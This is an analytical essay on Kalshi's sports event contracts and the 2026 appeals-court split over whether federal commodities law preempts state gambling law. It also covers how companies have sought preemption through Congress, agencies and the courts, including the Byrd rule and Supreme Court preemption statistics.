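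Some event contracts can work as hedges. A beach hotel, for example, could buy a contract that pays out if a hurricane hits. At first, Kalshi offered contracts on subjects such as economics, climate and politics. A competitor started selling sports contracts in December 2024, and Kalshi followed a month later.

Kalshi soon offered most of what a sportsbook does. For one game in January 2026, customers could trade on who would win, whether Tampa Bay would win by more than 2.5 points, whether the teams would combine for at least 45 points, and whether a particular player would score a touchdown. Judge Jane Roth listed these contracts in a dissent and found them "virtually indistinguishable" from the products of online sportsbooks. Kalshi itself had advertised them as "sports betting."

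Unlike a licensed sportsbook, Kalshi pays no state gambling tax. It also accepts customers from age 18, while sportsbooks usually have to turn away anyone under 21. Its customers traded more than $20 billion of contracts in 2025, mostly on sports, but that figure overstates what people spent because it counts each contract at the full dollar it could pay. Investors recently valued the company at $40 billion (Raymond, 2026, *Kalshi loses bid to prevent Maryland from policing prediction market*).

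### Listing a contract without approval

A licensed exchange can offer a new contract without the CFTC's permission if it certifies in writing that the contract complies with the Commodity Exchange Act and the CFTC's rules. Kalshi listed its sports contracts this way, so they reached customers across the country without any federal official first deciding that they were lawful.

Under a "special rule" that Congress added in 2010, the CFTC can later ban event contracts that it finds contrary to the public interest, if they involve one of six kinds of activity, including terrorism, assassination, war and "gaming." The CFTC's own 2011 regulation, Rule 40.11, is stricter because it provides that an exchange "shall not" list contracts that involve gaming, without requiring the CFTC to find first that they are contrary to the public interest. A separate paragraph of the rule lets the CFTC spend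 90 days reviewing a particular contract.

The CFTC used that review against Kalshi in 2023, when it blocked contracts on which party would control Congress. Kalshi sued, arguing that "gaming" meant contracts on games, which were unlikely to help anyone hedge a risk, and that elections were not games. Judge Jia Cobb, of the federal trial court in Washington, D.C., ruled for Kalshi in September 2024. The CFTC dropped its appeal in May 2025, when Kalshi was already selling contracts on games.

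In 2024, the CFTC proposed defining gaming to include elections and sports, which would have banned contracts on both. It withdrew the proposal in early 2026, under President Trump's appointees, and has taken no action against Kalshi's sports contracts.

### The Third Circuit's reading

In March 2025, New Jersey ordered Kalshi to stop offering sports bets in the state and to void existing ones. The state's constitution bars betting on college games played in New Jersey or involving its teams, and violating the state's sports betting law is a crime with fines of up to $100,000. Kalshi sued and won a preliminary injunction, a court order that blocks enforcement while the case continues.

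In *KalshiEX LLC v. Flaherty* (2026), the Third Circuit upheld the injunction on April 6 by two votes to one. The Commodity Exchange Act's definition of a swap covers any contract for a payment that depends on an event "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence." A football game has consequences for sponsors, advertisers, television networks and the teams' home cities, so Judge David Porter concluded that a contract on the result is a swap.

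New Jersey argued that the event itself must be tied to some financial measure, as an interest rate is. Porter answered that the words "associated with" require much less. Roth dissented but conceded that Kalshi's contracts "fit comfortably within the statutory definition" on a plain reading.

Porter next defined the field that federal law occupies as trading on CFTC-licensed exchanges. New Jersey had described it as sports gambling, which states have long regulated. Appeals court decisions going back to 1980 had held that federal law displaces state regulation of futures trading, and Porter saw no reason to treat swaps on the same exchanges differently. The statute also preserves state law for transactions off a licensed exchange, which suggests that it does not preserve state law for transactions on one.

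Porter also found conflict preemption, reasoning that Congress had created the CFTC to replace a patchwork of state rules and that a New Jersey ban would bring the patchwork back.

The presumption against preemption did not affect the result. In a footnote, Porter reasoned that states have traditionally regulated gambling within their borders but not across state lines. The statute's text would displace New Jersey's law even if the presumption applied.

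The court was deciding only whether Kalshi should get temporary protection. For that, the Third Circuit required Kalshi to show a "reasonable chance" of winning, which can be less than an even chance.

### Roth's dissent

Roth would have decided the case on the presumption against preemption. The CFTC has no expertise in sports betting, and Roth argued that if Congress had wanted the agency to become a national gambling commission, Congress would have said so plainly. New Jersey was also claiming power only over bets made inside the state.

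Roth rejected field preemption for two reasons. First, trading on licensed exchanges is only part of futures trading, and Roth thought federal control of a subfield could not overcome the presumption. This is the weaker reason, because the Supreme Court has treated narrow subjects such as nuclear safety as federal fields. Second, the statute contains savings clauses for state regulators and state courts, and Roth argued that Congress could not have meant to exclude states completely if it left them some authority. Porter read the clause on regulators as subordinate to the CFTC's exclusive jurisdiction, because it begins "Except as hereinabove provided," and read the clause on courts as protecting ordinary lawsuits over matters such as fraud.

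Roth's dissent is more persuasive on conflict preemption. Kalshi argued that it could not obey both governments because the CFTC requires exchanges to give traders "impartial access" and New Jersey would make it exclude people or contracts. Roth replied that the access rule stops an exchange from favoring wealthy members but does not require it to offer every contract in every state. At the hearing, New Jersey's lawyer named another company, Sporttrade, that sold event contracts in the state and followed both sets of rules.

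Rule 40.11 also prohibited gaming contracts. If the contracts were already illegal under federal law, a state ban on them could hardly obstruct that law. The majority pointed out that the CFTC had chosen not to enforce the rule against sports contracts, but Roth answered that an agency cannot displace state law by ignoring its own regulation.

Roth also cited the 2010 Senate debate, in which Senator Blanche Lincoln of Arkansas warned that it would be "quite easy" to construct event contracts around the Super Bowl, the Kentucky Derby or the Masters golf tournament. She said such contracts would have no real commercial purpose and that the CFTC should prevent them. Fifteen years later, she was one of seven former members of Congress who joined a brief supporting Kalshi in this case.

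Kalshi can also cite the special rule, which lets the CFTC ban gaming contracts on the exchanges it regulates. Congress had little reason to grant that power if such contracts were outside the CFTC's jurisdiction. But a power to ban a contract does not necessarily include a power to protect it from state law when the CFTC chooses not to ban it.

### How much would count as a swap?

Kalshi's reading of "swap" is hard to limit. Roth gave the example of two neighbors who bet on a ping-pong game. The result has a financial consequence, at least for them, so the bet would be a swap. Federal law bars ordinary people from trading swaps except on a licensed exchange, so the neighbors would be breaking federal law, and so would every customer of a state-licensed sportsbook.

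Porter called these scenarios "far-fetched." Congress gave the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission power to refine the definition, and in 2012 the agencies excluded some consumer transactions from it. But the majority did not explain why a Kalshi contract on a football game is a swap and a DraftKings bet on the same game is not. If both are swaps, Congress accidentally outlawed the sports betting industry in 2010, eight years before the Supreme Court let most states legalize it.

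### Three courts rule for the states

On August 28, 2026, in a case from Nevada, the Ninth Circuit held that Kalshi was unlikely to prove that its sports contracts are swaps. DeFi Rate's *Ninth Circuit Deals Kalshi Major Blow* reports that the judges found no workable limit in Kalshi's reading of the definition of a swap, under which ordinary sports bets and even bingo could qualify. They treated the definition as ambiguous and were reluctant to read it as radically changing gambling law. Turtle Talk's *Ninth Circuit holds that Kalshi unlikely to succeed on claim* (2026) quotes the court as writing that Congress "did not take a wrecking ball" to decades of sports gambling regulation.

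The court also rejected field and conflict preemption. It required a clear sign that Congress meant to let the CFTC displace the states' long-standing role in gambling, a requirement close to the presumption that Porter thought irrelevant. Kalshi could obey Nevada law by using customers' locations to block those in the state (geofencing). Like Roth, the court relied on Rule 40.11. Katten's *Sports Bets or Swaps* reports that the judges found Kalshi's contracts on results, point spreads and players' performances related to gaming "under any reasonable interpretation."

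Judge Kenneth Lee wrote separately that the Third Circuit had taken a "more literalist approach to textualism," according to Freshfields, a law firm. He stressed that Indian tribes have historically regulated sports gambling alongside the states. The court sent Kalshi's election contracts back to the trial judge (Holland & Knight, 2026). According to Katten, the court did not address another part of the definition, which covers contracts "commonly known to the trade" as swaps.

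The Sixth Circuit ruled on September 25 in two cases, one from Tennessee, where a federal judge had granted Kalshi an injunction, and one from Ohio, where a federal judge had refused. Judge Julia Smith Gibbons held that Kalshi had not shown that its sports contracts meet the definition of a swap. The court also held that even if the contracts are swaps, the Commodity Exchange Act does not preempt the two states' gambling laws, either expressly or by implication.

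The second holding hurts Kalshi more, because a new federal definition of "swap" would not get around it. It is also harder to reconcile with the older rulings that keep states from regulating futures exchanges. The court had helped Kalshi a year earlier in a different case by deciding that regulating interstate gambling is not a traditional state role. Porter had cited that decision in the footnote on the presumption.

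The Fourth Circuit ruled 2-1 for Maryland on November 17. The two judges in the majority, Roger Gregory and Stephanie Thacker, wrote separately and gave different reasons why state gambling law may still apply. Gregory wrote that Congress "knows how to displace traditional state police powers when it chooses to." Judge DeAndrea Benjamin dissented, arguing that the contracts are swaps for the CFTC to regulate. Kalshi told Raymond that the decision showed there was "no unified coherent legal argument against prediction markets."

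| Court | Ruling in 2026 | Are the sports contracts swaps? | Does federal law displace state gambling law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third Circuit (New Jersey) | April 6, by 2–1 | Yes | Yes. Federal law occupies the field of trading on licensed exchanges, and a state ban would obstruct it |
| Ninth Circuit (Nevada) | August 28 | Probably not | Probably not. Congress did not clearly displace the states |
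| Sixth Circuit (Ohio and Tennessee) | September 25 | Kalshi has not shown it | No, even if the contracts are swaps |
| Fourth Circuit (Maryland) | November 17, by 2–1 | The dissenting judge said yes | Maryland may enforce its law, for reasons on which the two majority judges differed |

Gregory's remark echoes Roth's earlier point about the statute. When Congress exempted swaps from the Commodity Exchange Act, it expressly overrode state gambling and bucket-shop laws for them, but it wrote no such clause for contracts on licensed exchanges. Kalshi's supporters can answer that Congress did not need one, because the CFTC already had exclusive jurisdiction over those contracts.

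The states have the better argument about sports contracts, even though the statutory definition of a swap is broad enough to include them if a court reads it literally. The same reading would make ordinary sportsbooks illegal, and nobody, including the CFTC, has acted as if that were true since 2010. Kalshi's argument is much better for contracts on things like interest rates or crop yields, where the older futures cases apply and states have no long history of regulation.

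### How the CFTC changed sides

The CFTC tried to stop Kalshi's election contracts in 2023, but by early 2026 it was defending the company's sports contracts in court. On February 17 it told the Ninth Circuit that states were undermining its exclusive jurisdiction, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kalshi Sued by Nevada After Ninth Circuit Clears the Way* (2026). The same day, the court refused to shield Kalshi during its appeal, and Nevada immediately sued the company in state court.

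The CFTC then began suing states itself. In April 2026 it and the Justice Department sued Arizona, Connecticut and Illinois. Arizona had brought criminal charges against Kalshi the month before. Law360's *Where the Preemption Fight Over Prediction Markets Stands* (2026) reports that by May the federal government had won its first preliminary injunction. The CFTC also sued Utah, which was bringing criminal charges, and Louisiana, over a shutdown of prediction markets.

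An exchange facing criminal charges would normally have to raise preemption as a defense in state court. These suits instead let the federal government ask a federal judge to stop the state, which a supporting brief cannot do. This help depends on who is president, as the Justice Department showed when it abandoned its net neutrality suit against California.

The CFTC has also pressed its exchanges to ease geographic restrictions, according to The Defiant's *Kalshi Loses Maryland Sports-Betting Appeal in Split Ruling* (2026). That could matter in court, because the Ninth Circuit found that Kalshi could use geofencing to obey both governments. If the CFTC required exchanges to serve customers in every state, Kalshi could argue that it was impossible to follow both that requirement and Nevada's law, much as generic drug makers did when federal rules fixed their labels. A court would still have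 to decide whether Congress had given the CFTC the power to impose that requirement.

### The December 2026 rule

On December 4, 2026, the CFTC approved a final rule, "Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations," which amends Rule 40.11 and adds an appendix on event contracts that involve listed activities, such as gaming (Newsroom America, *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities*, 2026). The rule replaces the blanket bans with a two-step public-interest test (Gayed, *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook*, 2026). Under the statute, the CFTC can ban a contract only if it finds both that the contract involves a listed activity and that it is contrary to the public interest.

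Federal rules will therefore no longer automatically forbid the sports contracts that Kalshi sells. The change removes an argument that Roth and the Ninth Circuit both used. According to Freshfields, the CFTC had described its proposal as codifying its long-standing practice of reviewing contracts case by case. But the old text also included a flat rule that exchanges "shall not" list gaming contracts.

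The rule helps Kalshi much less against its opponents' other arguments. It addresses the public interest, but the definition of a swap is in the statute. Since the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, judges do not have to accept the CFTC's reading of that definition. Congress gave the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission joint power to refine it, and a rule under that power would probably carry more weight. Neither kind of rule would overcome the Sixth Circuit's second holding.

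The new rule takes effect 60 days after publication, according to CoinLab's *CFTC finalizes public-interest test for prediction markets* (2026), so it cannot apply before February 2027.

A day earlier, the CFTC had proposed strict rules on advertising to retail customers. The proposed rules respond to a weakness in the federal position. At the Fourth Circuit's hearing in May, Gregory asked why the CFTC had no rules designed for sports contracts, according to InGame, a gambling news site. The contracts were trading under much the same rules as interest-rate swaps. Kalshi's lawyer, William Havemann, blamed Judge Cobb's 2024 ruling, which had undercut the CFTC's earlier proposal.

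States have had years to write rules for sports betting, including age limits and measures against addiction. If Kalshi won nationally before the CFTC had comparable protections in force, customers would lose some state protections and have no federal ones in their place. This would be partial null preemption, since federal law would still cover matters such as fraud and market manipulation.

### The request to the Supreme Court

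On September 2, 2026, New Jersey asked the Supreme Court to review the Third Circuit's decision. NPR's *New Jersey asks Supreme Court to resolve fight over Kalshi's future* (2026) describes a fight between dozens of states and an industry that the Trump administration strongly backs.

*39 States, the Cabazon Band and the NFL Ask the Supreme Court* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that in October, Ohio led 38 other states and the District of Columbia in urging the Court to take the case. Thirty-four states had supported New Jersey in the Third Circuit. The National Football League and the Cabazon Band, a California tribe, also asked for review. The tribe won the 1987 Supreme Court case that opened the way for casinos on Indian land, and unlicensed competitors operating through phones threaten that business.

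In December, Kalshi asked the Supreme Court to reject New Jersey's petition as premature, arguing that the lower courts should first consider the CFTC's new rules, according to Tupikova's *Kalshi Tells Supreme Court New Jersey Petition Is Premature* (2026). Kalshi has other reasons to prefer delay. It won the New Jersey case, and the three later rulings give the justices several ways to decide against it. Delay also lets it keep selling sports contracts wherever no court or regulator has stopped it.

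Kalshi's request is still reasonable because the courts disagree mainly about the statute, which the CFTC cannot change. The argument against it is that Rule 40.11 has changed since the Third Circuit decided the case, and courts often prefer to see how a new regulation works first. Until the Supreme Court acts, the same football contract has federal protection in New Jersey but not in Maryland.

### What is new about the strategy

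Mobile phone companies, derivatives dealers and drug distributors each persuaded Congress to pass a law that displaced state rules, and Vonage persuaded the FCC to issue an order that did the same. Kalshi started selling sports contracts without first obtaining either, because filing a certificate with the CFTC was enough. It classified the contracts, which states regulate as gambling, as swaps so that they would fall under an exclusive-jurisdiction clause that Congress had written for futures exchanges.

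Delay usually hurts companies seeking preemption, but this approach shifts the burden to the states. The companies that wanted Barney Frank's online gambling bill could not operate legally while they waited for Congress. Kalshi started nationally, and the states had to stop it one at a time, through letters, lawsuits and criminal charges. It had lost in three of four appeals courts by the time Raymond reported the $40 billion valuation. It could also use money from its customers and investors to keep litigating.

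FanDuel and DraftKings, which had taken the slower route, launched their own prediction markets in December 2025. This let them offer sports contracts in states such as California and Texas that had not legalized sports betting.

The strategy works only if an old statute happens to contain a broad definition and a strong jurisdiction clause. Congress defined swaps broadly in 2010 to bring the derivatives market under supervision after the financial crisis, not to change who regulates sports betting. Lincoln's speech is among the few signs that anyone in Congress considered the subject. When companies win preemption from Congress directly, they usually get a clause that names the state laws it displaces, which leaves courts much less to interpret. Kalshi has to persuade judges that a statute written for another purpose settles who regulates sports betting.

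The CFTC's support also helps prediction markets less than it seems to. The agency can decline to ban a contract, sue states and rewrite its own rules, but it has now argued both for and against letting exchanges sell contracts that resemble bets. Courts give less weight to an agency's view when that view has changed, as the FDA found when it tried to preempt drug lawsuits.

If the Supreme Court rules for the states, Kalshi could lose more than its future sports business. In a 2025 letter, New Jersey demanded that it void existing bets, and other states have sought penalties for past sales. Kalshi has also warned that a proposed order in New York could shut down its exchange, according to The Defiant. Swap dealers who faced a similar danger persuaded Congress to remove it by statute, but Kalshi has built its sports business without that protection.

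## Which arguments persuaded Congress and the courts?

Kalshi is asking judges for the kind of protection from state law that Congress gave swap dealers. Three of the four appeals courts that have ruled on its sports contracts have refused. Telephone, drug and online gambling companies also found that the same argument could succeed in one forum and fail in another. The table shows how the six main arguments fared.

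| Argument | In Congress | Before an agency | In court |
|---|---|---|---|
| A patchwork of state rules costs too much | Won for internet taxes (1998) and drug tracking (2013); lost for the AI moratorium (2025) | Won at the FCC for broadband (2017) | Lost for broadband (2019); won in one of four prediction-market appeals (2026) |
| Businesses need legal certainty | Won for swaps (1992 and 2000) | Won at the CFTC for swaps (1993) | Hardly tested |
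| The service crosses state lines by nature | Won for mobile phones (1993); lost for online poker (2012) | Won at the FCC for Vonage (2004) | Won for Vonage (2007); lost for broadband (2019) |
| Business will move abroad | Won for swaps (2000); lost for online gambling, whose supporters wanted to bring bets back from offshore sites | Little used | Little used |
| An expert agency should decide | Rarely the main argument | Won at the FDA for drug labels (2006) | Lost for brand-name drugs (2009); won for medical devices (2008) and pesticides (2026), which have express clauses |
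| A company cannot obey both laws | Rarely needed | Rarely needed | Lost for brand-name drugs (2009); won for generic drugs (2011 and 2013); lost for prediction markets in the Ninth Circuit (2026) |

### Policy arguments and the text of the law

A member of Congress can vote for preemption simply because fifty sets of rules cost too much, but a judge needs a federal law that displaces the state one. A company that complains about cost in court therefore has to connect the complaint to something Congress enacted. Plaintiff Magazine (2008), written for lawyers who sue companies, advised its readers that preemption cases depend on "very detailed and painstaking analysis" of the particular laws.

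When Congress writes a clear preemption clause, a state may accept it without a lawsuit. After Congress barred states from regulating mobile phone rates, the Georgia Department of Law (1994) accepted that Congress had partly preempted the state's power "by clear expression."

In the 2026 Roundup case, too, Monsanto's owner warned of a patchwork of fifty labels, but the company won on the wording of the pesticide statute's express preemption clause. Spill's *The Antipreemption Court*, a commentary written before the ruling, counted Justice Thomas among the skeptics of preemption and doubted that there were five reliable votes for it. Yet Thomas joined the seven-justice majority, as did Justices Sotomayor and Kagan, according to Hjelmaas's *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*.

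Vonage is the clearest exception, because it won without an express preemption clause. It helped that its argument rested on a fact about the product, and that the court was reviewing an agency's finding, which judges usually accept if it is reasonable. The court left open whether Congress had given the FCC the power to preempt, and the FCC's order on broadband later failed on that question.

Other courts have accepted policy arguments under obstacle preemption, which displaces state laws that obstruct a federal purpose. The Third Circuit relied partly on it when it ruled for Kalshi. The Supreme Court also relied on it in the airbag case, which is why the Congressional Research Service warns Congress that its laws may displace more state law than their express preemption clauses do.

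Companies can't count on the obstacle preemption test. In *An Empirical Study of Obstacle Preemption in the Supreme Court*, Dickinson (2011) studied about fifteen years of decisions and found that the usual left-right voting pattern broke down and that a coalition of justices was forming against obstacle preemption.

Good policy arguments also failed in Congress. Online poker crosses state lines as easily as phone calls do, but Congress passed none of the bills to license it nationally.

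### Larger bills that carried preemption

Companies may have won in Congress because of the bill that carried their provision, whatever the merits of their argument. Four of the measures in these industries became law inside much larger bills:

| Measure | Bill that carried it | Earlier votes |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on state regulation of mobile phone rates | Budget act, August 1993 | The House passed an auction bill in March 1993; the rate ban came later |
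| Internet tax moratorium | Spending package, October 1998 | Passed the House by voice vote and the Senate 96–2 |
| Derivatives act | Spending package, December 2000 | Passed the House 377–4 |
| Online gambling payments act | Port security act, October 2006 | Passed the House 317–93 |

The 2006 act reinforced state gambling laws and did not displace them, but its supporters used the same method.

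In 1998, 2000 and 2006, supporters had already persuaded a large majority of at least one chamber. They mainly lacked time in the Senate, where a single member can delay a bill for weeks. Senator Phil Gramm held up the derivatives bill in 2000 while he sought changes, and congressional leaders then put the revised version in the year's final spending package. In 2006 the Senate majority leader, Bill Frist, had the gambling measure added to the port security bill just before Congress left to campaign.

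The 1993 mobile phone provision is a different case because it was part of a budget act. The act passed the House by two votes and the Senate on Vice President Gore's tie-breaking vote. Members were voting on President Clinton's taxes and spending cuts, and few can have based their decision on phone rates. Gregson (2003), in *Ghosts of OBRA*, called the act a tax bill that "happened to include transformational wireless provisions."

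The argument still mattered to the committee that wrote the provision. Tobias's *Notwithstanding Section 2(B)* quotes the committee's finding that mobile services "by their nature, operate without regard to state lines." But the rate ban was in the same section of the act as the new airwave auctions, which Congress expected to raise $10.2 billion over five years, according to Allard's *The New Spectrum Auction Law* (1993). Related airwaves bills had passed the House in 1990 and 1991 but died in the Senate. A president who needed money to reduce the deficit finally got the auctions passed, along with the rate ban.

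Events in 1994 suggest that putting the earlier ban on state rate regulation in the budget act helped it pass. That year, the Clinton administration proposed a similar ban for other phone carriers that faced competition, along with new federal rules for broadband networks. These proposals were meant for ordinary telecommunications bills, which state regulators could fight directly. The regulators' national association voted to oppose the broadband plan, and a House committee added language to one of the bills protecting some state powers. None of the bills became law that year. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 barred states from keeping out new competitors but included no general ban on state rate regulation.

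Attaching a measure to a larger bill does not guarantee that it passes. Senator Harry Reid tried to attach an online poker measure to a tax package in December 2010 and failed. The Senate stripped the AI moratorium from a budget bill in 2025. Drug distributors, by contrast, won preemption in a bill entirely about medicines. A larger bill seems to help most when a measure already has broad support but too little time to pass on its own, or when few members notice it.

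### The Byrd rule

The 1993 budget act went through reconciliation, a fast procedure for bills that change federal taxes and spending. The Senate can debate a reconciliation bill for only 20 hours, so opponents cannot filibuster it, and it needs only a simple majority to pass. Most other bills need 60 votes to end debate, which gives senators a strong reason to put unrelated policies into reconciliation bills.

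In 1985 Senator Robert Byrd of West Virginia complained that the bill then before the Senate contained 122 unrelated items, and the Senate adopted his rule against them by 96 votes to 0. Under the rule, which is now permanent, a provision is out of order if it does any of the following:

- It changes neither federal spending or revenue nor the "terms and conditions" on which the government spends or collects money.
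- It costs money when the committee responsible has missed its budget target.
- It falls outside that committee's subject area.
- Its budget effect is "merely incidental" to its policy effect.
- It adds to the deficit after the years that the bill covers.
- It changes Social Security.

The rule applies only if a senator objects. The presiding officer then decides whether the provision breaks the rule, with advice from the parliamentarian, the Senate's expert on procedure. If it does, the Senate removes the provision and continues with the rest of the bill, unless 60 senators vote to keep it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Budget Reconciliation Process* (2022) counts 83 objections under the rule between 1985 and 2022, of which 73 succeeded at least in part. Senators tried to waive the rule 69 times and failed 60 times.

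A clause in a reconciliation bill that barred states from requiring AI developers to report incidents within 72 hours would fail the Byrd rule's first test because it would not change federal spending or revenue. Its sponsors could instead offer states $500 million in AI grants and require any state that takes the money to suspend its reporting law. Legislative Procedure's *What the Byrd Rule Actually Does* describes this technique of making a ban a condition on spending. The clause could still fail as "merely incidental" if the parliamentarian thought its effect on AI policy far outweighed the grants. Any state that refused the money could also keep its law.

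The parliamentarian's advice can depend on fine distinctions. In 2015 Republicans wanted to repeal the requirement that most Americans have health insurance. The Congressional Research Service's *The Senate's Byrd Rule* (2025) reports that the parliamentarian advised against allowing the repeal, even though repealing it together with a similar rule for employers would have saved about $147 billion. Those savings were small next to a policy that covered 270 million people. The parliamentarian accepted a clause that kept the requirement but cut the penalty for ignoring it to zero. This clause had much the same practical effect, but it changed only a federal charge.

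The ban on state price controls for mobile phone service got through a strict review. Senator James Sasser, who chaired the Budget Committee, estimated that negotiators had removed more than 150 items from the 1993 bill because of the Byrd rule. The link to the auctions probably protected the ban, since bidders would pay more for a license free of state price controls. It may also have survived because no senator cared enough to object.

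### Who stood to lose

Preemption passed most easily when few organized groups stood to lose from it. The states collected no revenue from applying gambling law to swaps, so they had little reason to defend that power in 2000. Some customers might later have used gambling law to escape a losing swap, but nobody could identify them in advance. In 2013 most states had no drug-tracking rules comparable to California's, so they had little to lose from a federal ceiling.

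Organized opponents who could not block a bill often got concessions. State utility commissions, which had a national association, kept their authority over the "other terms and conditions" of mobile service. The House committee took these to include billing disputes, zoning and the wholesale supply of network capacity to resellers. In 1998 the states that already taxed internet access got their exemption.

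Online gambling companies faced opponents that had their own gambling revenue to protect, such as the state lotteries. Drug companies faced the lawyers who represent injured patients. The patients are scattered, but their lawyers are well organized and earn their living from the lawsuits that preemption would end. That probably helps explain why Congress never passed a general preemption clause for prescription drugs.

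Organized opposition by states has mattered less in court than the number of states involved would suggest. Greve, Klick and colleagues (2016), in *Preemption in the Rehnquist and Roberts Courts*, found that the Supreme Court rejected preemption in 55 percent of cases in which at least 22 states had filed supporting briefs, compared with 32 percent of cases with no such briefs. But the difference disappeared when they controlled for whether a state was a party and for the position of the Solicitor General, the Justice Department official who represents the federal government before the Court.

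States also tend to file briefs when another state is already a party, which is where their briefs add least. They file less often in disputes between companies and individuals, where the justices may hear no one else defend state law. The brief that 39 states and the District of Columbia filed in the New Jersey case against Kalshi may therefore matter less than the Solicitor General's advice.

In a sample of cases, the side arguing for preemption won 73 percent of the 55 in which the Solicitor General supported it and 22 percent of the 41 in which the Solicitor General opposed it. These figures do not prove that the Solicitor General changes the justices' minds, because the office may be good at picking the side that will win. The federal government backed Wyeth's preemption argument in the Phenergan case and lost.

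### How often preemption wins at the Supreme Court

*Preemption in the Rehnquist Court* (Greve and Klick, 2006) counted 105 preemption rulings between 1986 and 2004, and the Court ruled for preemption in 52 percent of them. A later study by Greve, Klick and two coauthors extended the count to 135 cases, ending in 2013. In the table, a case is contested if more than two justices dissented.

| Supreme Court terms | Cases | Preemption won | Contested cases |
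|---|---|---|---|
| 1986–1993 | 58 | 52% | 20% |
| 1994–2004 | 49 | 51% | 20% |
| 2005–2012 | 28 | 71% | 43% |
| All | 135 | 55% | 25% |

Preemption won more often after John Roberts became chief justice in 2005, but the increase came from cases with two or fewer dissents, in which it won 80 percent of the time. Three of these were unanimous rulings under a single broadly worded transportation clause. In cases with three or more dissents, preemption won 58 percent of the time, about the same as before, so the increase may not reflect a shift toward business. The period also had only 28 cases, and six different results would have brought the overall rate back to half.

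Between 1986 and 2004, preemption claims succeeded less often when a state was a party than when it was not. In the second half of that period, they succeeded in 38 percent of cases with a state party and 67 percent of cases without one. The gap disappeared after 2005. Greve and colleagues attribute the change mainly to the mix of cases, which included three immigration disputes with Arizona as well as the transportation cases.

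Most preemption disputes do not divide judges along party lines. Greve and colleagues cite Bradley Joondeph's study of 560 federal appeals court rulings from 2005 to 2009, more than 94 percent of which were unanimous. In the most contested cases, however, Republican appointees voted for preemption 73 percent of the time and Democratic appointees 21 percent.

A win rate also doesn't show how lawsuits build on one another. In injury cases, lawyers who lose on one theory can try another, so a company must defeat every theory to avoid liability. Generic drug makers had to defeat claims about warnings in 2011 and then claims about a drug's design in 2013. Companies and states that lose in the Supreme Court can seldom get Congress to reverse the result, though the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 effectively undid a 2007 ruling that had shielded national banks' subsidiaries from state regulators.

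The Court has ruled both for and against preemption in 2026. Two months before the Roundup decision, it held in *Hencely v. Fluor* that federal law did not block a soldier's state-law injury claim against a military contractor.

### Limits of the sample

These percentages don't show how likely a company is to win when it raises preemption in an ordinary lawsuit. The Supreme Court usually chooses cases on which lower courts disagree, so it hears few easy ones. Landmark rulings are even less typical. Greve and Klick complain that scholars focus on a handful of them, although more than half of the preemption rulings they counted were unanimous. *Wyeth v. Levine* and the airbag case, two of the most influential rulings, both split the justices.

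The telephone, derivatives, drug and gambling industries are also a biased sample, because they stand out for having fought state regulation. Some companies instead adapt to state rules, or persuade a legislature to soften a bill before it passes, and leave little trace in the case law. Insurers, for example, have been regulated mostly by the states since Congress confirmed the arrangement in 1945. A study of industries that didn't fight might find that preemption is less useful than it looks here, or that companies ask for it only when they have a good chance of getting it.

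The effects of the arguments are also hard to separate. Swap dealers argued for legal certainty and warned about foreign competition in the same campaign, so nobody can tell which argument persuaded Congress. Drug distributors complained of a patchwork while a meningitis outbreak was pushing Congress to pass a drug safety bill. The cases are not independent either. The disputes over mobile phones, Vonage and broadband all involved the FCC and section 152(b) of the 1934 act, and all three might have gone differently if the act had divided power differently.

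## Which agency designs kept states out, and which did not?

The law that deregulated swap dealers in 2000 lasted less than ten years in its original form, while the 1993 ban on state regulation of mobile phone rates is still in force. This is partly because of how Congress divided the work between federal agencies and the states.

The table rates seven designs by whether they held up in court and whether Congress later changed them. Congress rarely reopens a statute, so its inaction is weaker evidence of success than a court ruling.

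| Design | Example | In court | In Congress afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive federal jurisdiction over licensed exchanges | Futures, 1974 | Held for futures; three of four appeals courts rejected it for sports contracts in 2026 | Let states pursue off-exchange trades from 1983; extended the design to exchange-traded swaps in 2010 |
| Exemption from federal rules plus a clause blocking state law, with no market supervisor | Swaps, 2000 | Hardly tested | Added federal supervision in 2010 but kept the block on state gambling law |
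| Federal approval of each product, with a preemption clause | Medical devices, 1976 | Held in 2008 for devices that had the full review | A bill to reverse that ruling failed |
| Federal approval of each product, without a clause | Prescription drugs | Failed for brand-name makers in 2009; worked for generic makers in 2011 and 2013 | No change |
| Ban on one kind of state rule, with the rest saved | Mobile phone rates, 1993 | Held in 1996; the FCC failed to stretch it to billing in 2006 | No change |
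| Agency disclaims its own authority and forbids states to act | Broadband, 2017 | Failed in 2019 | No change |
| Compensation fund in place of most lawsuits | Vaccines, 1986 | Held in 2011 | Kept |

Preemption usually failed where an agency or a company claimed more than Congress had written into law. The FCC had no preemption clause covering broadband, brand-name drug makers had none for prescription drugs, and Kalshi relies on a clause that does not mention gambling. Generic drug makers are the main exception, because the rule that they must copy the brand's label was enough for preemption without a clause.

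Congress made its biggest correction to the Commodity Futures Modernization Act, a case of null preemption, in which federal law blocks state rules without replacing them. The internet tax ban was also null preemption, but Congress made it permanent. The tax ban costs states some revenue, while the lack of supervision under the Commodity Futures Modernization Act helped bring down AIG.

### The bank regulator's 2004 rules

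American banks can choose between a state charter and a national one. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bureau of the Treasury, charters and supervises national banks. At the end of 2017, 888 national banks held almost $11 trillion in assets, about twice as much as the 4,040 state banks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Banking Law*.

In the early 2000s many states passed laws against predatory mortgages, and in 2004 the OCC responded with broad preemption rules. National banks no longer had to follow state rules on loan terms, disclosures, licensing and escrow accounts, among other things. The OCC's rules generally preempted any state law that would "obstruct, impair, or condition" a bank's federal powers. The OCC (2004) argued that uniform, predictable standards would make banks safer and more efficient. It also barred national banks from making loans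 based mainly on the value of the borrower's home, without regard to the borrower's ability to repay, so borrowers still had some federal protection.

JPMorgan Chase and HSBC switched from New York charters to national ones that year. National banks pay the OCC's supervisory fees, so the agency had a financial reason to offer them freedom from state law. Some critics call this rivalry between chartering agencies "competition in laxity," while its defenders think it keeps regulators responsive.

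The OCC's position prevailed in its first Supreme Court test, *Watters v. Wachovia Bank* (2007). Michigan wanted to register and inspect Wachovia Mortgage, a state-chartered company owned by a national bank. The Court ruled against Michigan because state inspections would burden the bank's federally authorized lending, whether the bank made the loans itself or through a subsidiary.

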